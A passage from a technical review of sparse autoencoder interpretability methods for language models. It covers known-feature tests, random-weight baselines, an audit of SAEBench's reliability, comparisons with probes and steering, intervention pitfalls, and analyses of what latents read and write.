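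| Readable | A stated kind of reader recovers the feature's strength to a stated accuracy |
| Correctly identified | The direction found is the one that French adds to the activation |
| Able to replace the original | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction takes the activation's place |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes the output by the expected route |
| Predictive of new behaviour | An account of how the network uses the feature correctly predicts experiments that played no part in building it |

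A dictionary vector can match a feature's direction even when removing its latent's contribution cannot affect the feature. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bal of a toy network with known features, 22 of which closely matched a dictionary vector, with a cosine above 0.90. For two of these features in a well-trained dictionary, and for up to 17 in a degraded one, the matching latent stayed inactive whenever the feature was present, so it had no contribution to remove.

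The dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens shared few latents with the 500-million-token reference but preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well. Two dictionaries with largely different directions can therefore both give usable reconstructions of the same activations.

The sixth claim is the hardest to support. The study of month arithmetic in Llama suggests the kind of evidence needed. Its account of how the model adds predicted how the model's answers would tend to change when the researchers copied activations between prompts.

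### Tests with known features

Identification is easiest to test on artificial activations, because the experimenter chooses the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if a dictionary vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

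When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

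This test is demanding. By the earlier estimate for basis pursuit, even a decoder that already knows every direction needs about 20 × ln(160), or 100, dimensions multiplied by a constant to recover 20 active strengths out of 3,200, and the artificial layer had only 100 dimensions. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the directions could be found in that case, and the other designs failed at a task that was possible.

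Networks that play board games are more realistic, since training produces their activations while the rules specify what there is to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on networks that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board. Board reconstruction measures how well the most precise latents together rebuild positions from new games. The best chess results were as follows:

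| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionary, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries detected some of what the network had learned, but much less than the probes did. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a dictionary can score well for a trivial reason, evidently just by placing pieces where they usually begin. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, board reconstruction was 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it excluded them.

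### Networks with random weights

In language models, the comparison with random weights is much less clear. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. One kind of copy kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else. A language model wrote explanations of 100 latents from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and judged from the explanation alone whether the marked tokens had activated the latent.

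On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and both were far above those for a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every word vector. But on the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

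A short calculation suggests why random networks can do so well. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer are already sums of sparse features, h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. Multiplying h by any matrix A gives

Ah = Σ fᵢ(Awᵢ),

which contains the same features with the same strengths, in new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on the sparse structure of language without having learned anything. Real layers are not linear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps even strengthen it. They did not establish whether this explains the results for Pythia. It would also help explain the contrast with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the list of moves.

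On this explanation, the latents from a random network can be accurate. A latent that detects the word "serendipitous" responds to a real property of the text, and the activation contains that property. But the latent would not be evidence of something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differ in the range of tokens that activate a latent. They measured this range by entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. However, entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because it was also high throughout the control with noise. Reproducibility also separates trained networks from random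 ones, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary vectors stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the encoder vectors stayed fixed. Training adjusted everything else. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents per token:

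| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed dictionary vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Dictionary vectors near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing scores measure how accurately one or five latents can detect a named concept, such as a profession or a language. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, copying some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Explanation scores, which are not in the table, were 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose dictionary vectors stayed near their initial values.

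Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones, and that the usual tests cannot establish that a dictionary's features are meaningful. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is too strong, because their comparison takes the best restricted version for each test and no single version comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every test. They also repeated the experiment with another design and at two other sites, one of them in Llama 3 8B. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

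The version with the best causal-editing score is also less random than it sounds. A random starting vector r and a feature direction w, both of length one, will be almost at right angles in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The vector 0.8r + 0.6w meets the restriction because its cosine with r is 0.8, but its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas an unrelated random vector's would typically be about 0.02. Training could therefore give every dictionary vector a large component of some feature and still meet the restriction.

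Some tests separate trained from random dictionaries better than others. Variance explained always separated them in these experiments, but the artificial data show that it can be high even when almost no features are right. Full training also did better on probing with five latents, where the best restricted version scored 3–8% lower. Causal editing was informative only at the site in the table, because nearly all scores at the other two were close to 0.5. In the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found that an autoencoder with fixed random dictionary vectors was much worse at controlling the model's answer through a few latents. The difference may have been clear there because the task has a known correct result for each edit.

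### An audit of SAEBench

A near tie between trained and random dictionaries could also mean that the test is too noisy to tell them apart. Chanin (2026) examined this possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for six of the tests in SAEBench, a widely used public collection.

He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation s, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s estimated from five runs, two autoencoders must differ by at least

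2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For SAEBench's original probing test with one latent, this comes to 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used that test, and their best random dictionary was only 0.03 below the trained one. They averaged over three training runs, which helps, but a gap of this size is near the limit of what the test can detect. A newer version, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can resolve differences of about 0.004.

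Chanin then checked three of the tests on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Many were arranged in trees like the one for animals and dogs, so that a specific feature could be active only if its parent was. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each and compared each one's test scores with how closely its dictionary vectors matched the true directions.

Probing scores generally rose as the learned directions matched the true ones more closely. With 16 latents, however, the test could not distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. Accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

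Two other tests did much worse:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents most associated with gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents that most damage a probe for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for the other categories are less affected.

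At its usual setting, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary, which had 4,096 true directions and exact strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with the dictionaries' true quality. On Gemma 2 2B, when the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

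Even the sounder tests are of limited use for choosing between similar designs. In a comparison of four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other measures, the best variant differed with each seed. Tests can also favor opposite choices. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on an unusually diverse selection of activations raised explanation scores in 79% of comparisons, while random selection generally gave better reconstruction.

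The audit could not check explanation scores or causal editing against known features, because both need a real language model. It recommends the newer probing test as the most reliable, but a repeatable probing score does not show whether the network uses the concept.

### Contests with simpler methods

Latents used to detect or change a particular concept are best judged against other methods for the same task. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison for detection in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni's team trained probes on latents and on ordinary activations under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on latents did better on some datasets but worse on average under every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

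AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, covers concept detection and steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, and so did adding a difference of means to the activations. According to Chanin, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind found similar weaknesses on a safety-relevant probing task. The team announced in the report's title that it was "deprioritising" research on sparse autoencoders.

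*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on steering and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov had argued that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. Selection could matter a great deal, because a latent that responds when a text mentions the sea may do little to make the model write about the sea. A comparison that picks latents by what activates them could therefore underestimate how well the autoencoder can steer.

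A more general defence of dictionaries is that they suit discovery better than detection. Detection starts with a named concept and labelled examples. A probe uses those labels to find the best vector for the concept, whereas a dictionary's training ignores them and may split the concept, mix it with another or leave exceptions, as it did with "short". We should therefore expect the probe to detect the concept better. But nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. A dictionary might reveal that the French texts in a dataset are unusually polite, and the researcher could then label politeness and train a probe for it.

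This argument explains the poor detection results well, but it does not show that dictionaries are good at discovery. Convincing explanations of latents are weak evidence that they are, because latents from random networks also receive convincing explanations. A direct test would be to give some people a dictionary and others a simpler aid, such as clusters of similar activations, and compare how many new and correct facts about the network each group found.

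### Interventions and their pitfalls

Evidence that a network uses a feature has to come from an intervention, and the result depends partly on what replaces the original activation.

The share of a layer's contribution that a reconstruction preserves depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.5 when a reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. If setting those activations to zero raises the loss to 10.0, the reconstruction preserves 1 − 0.5/7.0, or 93%, of the layer's contribution. If replacing them with their average raises the loss only to 5.0, the figure is 1 − 0.5/2.0, or 75%. SAEBench uses zero, while Makelov and colleagues argue for the average, so their percentages are not comparable.

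An intervention can also create an effect that the feature never has in normal use. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on all real text, but later layers would respond to any other value. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which French and English texts differ. Giving an English text the French value along this direction adds (0.5, 0.5) to its activation. The output changes because the second neuron is now 0.5, which never happens on real text. The researcher might conclude that the network uses this direction to represent French, even though no later layer reads the only neuron that carries this information. Changing each neuron separately would reveal the mistake by showing that only the second affects the output.

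Setting a latent to several times its normal maximum, as Templeton and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. Finding no effect can also mislead. If either of two latents is enough to produce a French reply, removing one changes nothing, even though the network uses both.

### A small component with a large effect

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported an experiment in which a small part of the activation mattered most for the output. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how small changes to a layer's activation affect the chance that the model produces that token, immediately or later, and averaged the result over many texts. This gave them one vector per token. They called the set of sparse, nonnegative combinations of these vectors J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of such sensitivities.

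To get a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues took the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into its nearest match in J-space, built from 16 token vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

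The test was a task in which the model had to name a member of a category. The researchers swapped part of one concept's vector for the corresponding part of another's, and counted a success if the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers:

| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-space component | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The token vectors themselves | 88% |

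A method that aims to explain variance could easily miss such a component, since a reconstruction without it would still account for about 93% of the concept vector. Braun and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, a direction with high variance and almost no effect. But nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders miss the J-space component. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-space only with individual dictionary vectors. A small fraction of these aligned with it, and the others mostly represented syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

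The experiment favours J-space to some extent, because its vectors come from measuring what makes the model produce particular words, and the task was to produce a particular word. The remainder may matter more for tasks such as keeping a sentence grammatical. The choice of 16 vectors was also somewhat arbitrary, the method ignores effects that a linear approximation cannot capture, and the models are proprietary. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. The experiment is still good evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance for naming a concept.

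### What a latent reads and writes

Researchers can also predict what a latent does from the weights alone and then test the prediction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as a pair of vectors. They compare the first, the encoder vector, with the model's input vector for each word. They compare the second, the dictionary vector, with the model's output vectors, as in the method that labels latents by their effect on the output.

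The researchers call a latent semantic if the ten words it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and if it favours a few words strongly. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models meet this standard, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The exact share depends on thresholds that the researchers chose themselves.

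In Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors give different results. In the early layers, hardly any latents promote a coherent group of output words, but many recognise a coherent group of input words. In the last layer, more than half promote a coherent group of output words. Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to model design, because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read and predict words, while Llama 3.1 has a separate set for each. A label based only on output would therefore miss what most of Llama's early latents do.

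To test the predictions, they removed semantic latents one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the word at the top of each latent's list. As a control for each one, they removed a nonsemantic latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a contribution of similar size. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

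The control shows that not every change of that size would have had the same effect. The result is still less surprising than it looks, because removing a vector that points towards a word's output vector should directly lower that word's score. The test confirms what the latent does once it is active, but it does not show that the network stores the concept in that latent as a unit, since a latent that had absorbed part of another feature could also pass.

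The latents that fail the semantic standard may still have a function. In each attention head, every position in the text produces a query and a key, and a position attends more to positions whose keys match its query. A latent can change a query or a key without promoting any word. In the indirect-object task, for instance, a latent that marked a name as repeated could reduce attention to that name. Liu and Deng calculate these effects on queries and keys from the next layer's weights and find that they are strongest in the middle of the network, where the fewest Gemma latents promote a coherent group of words.
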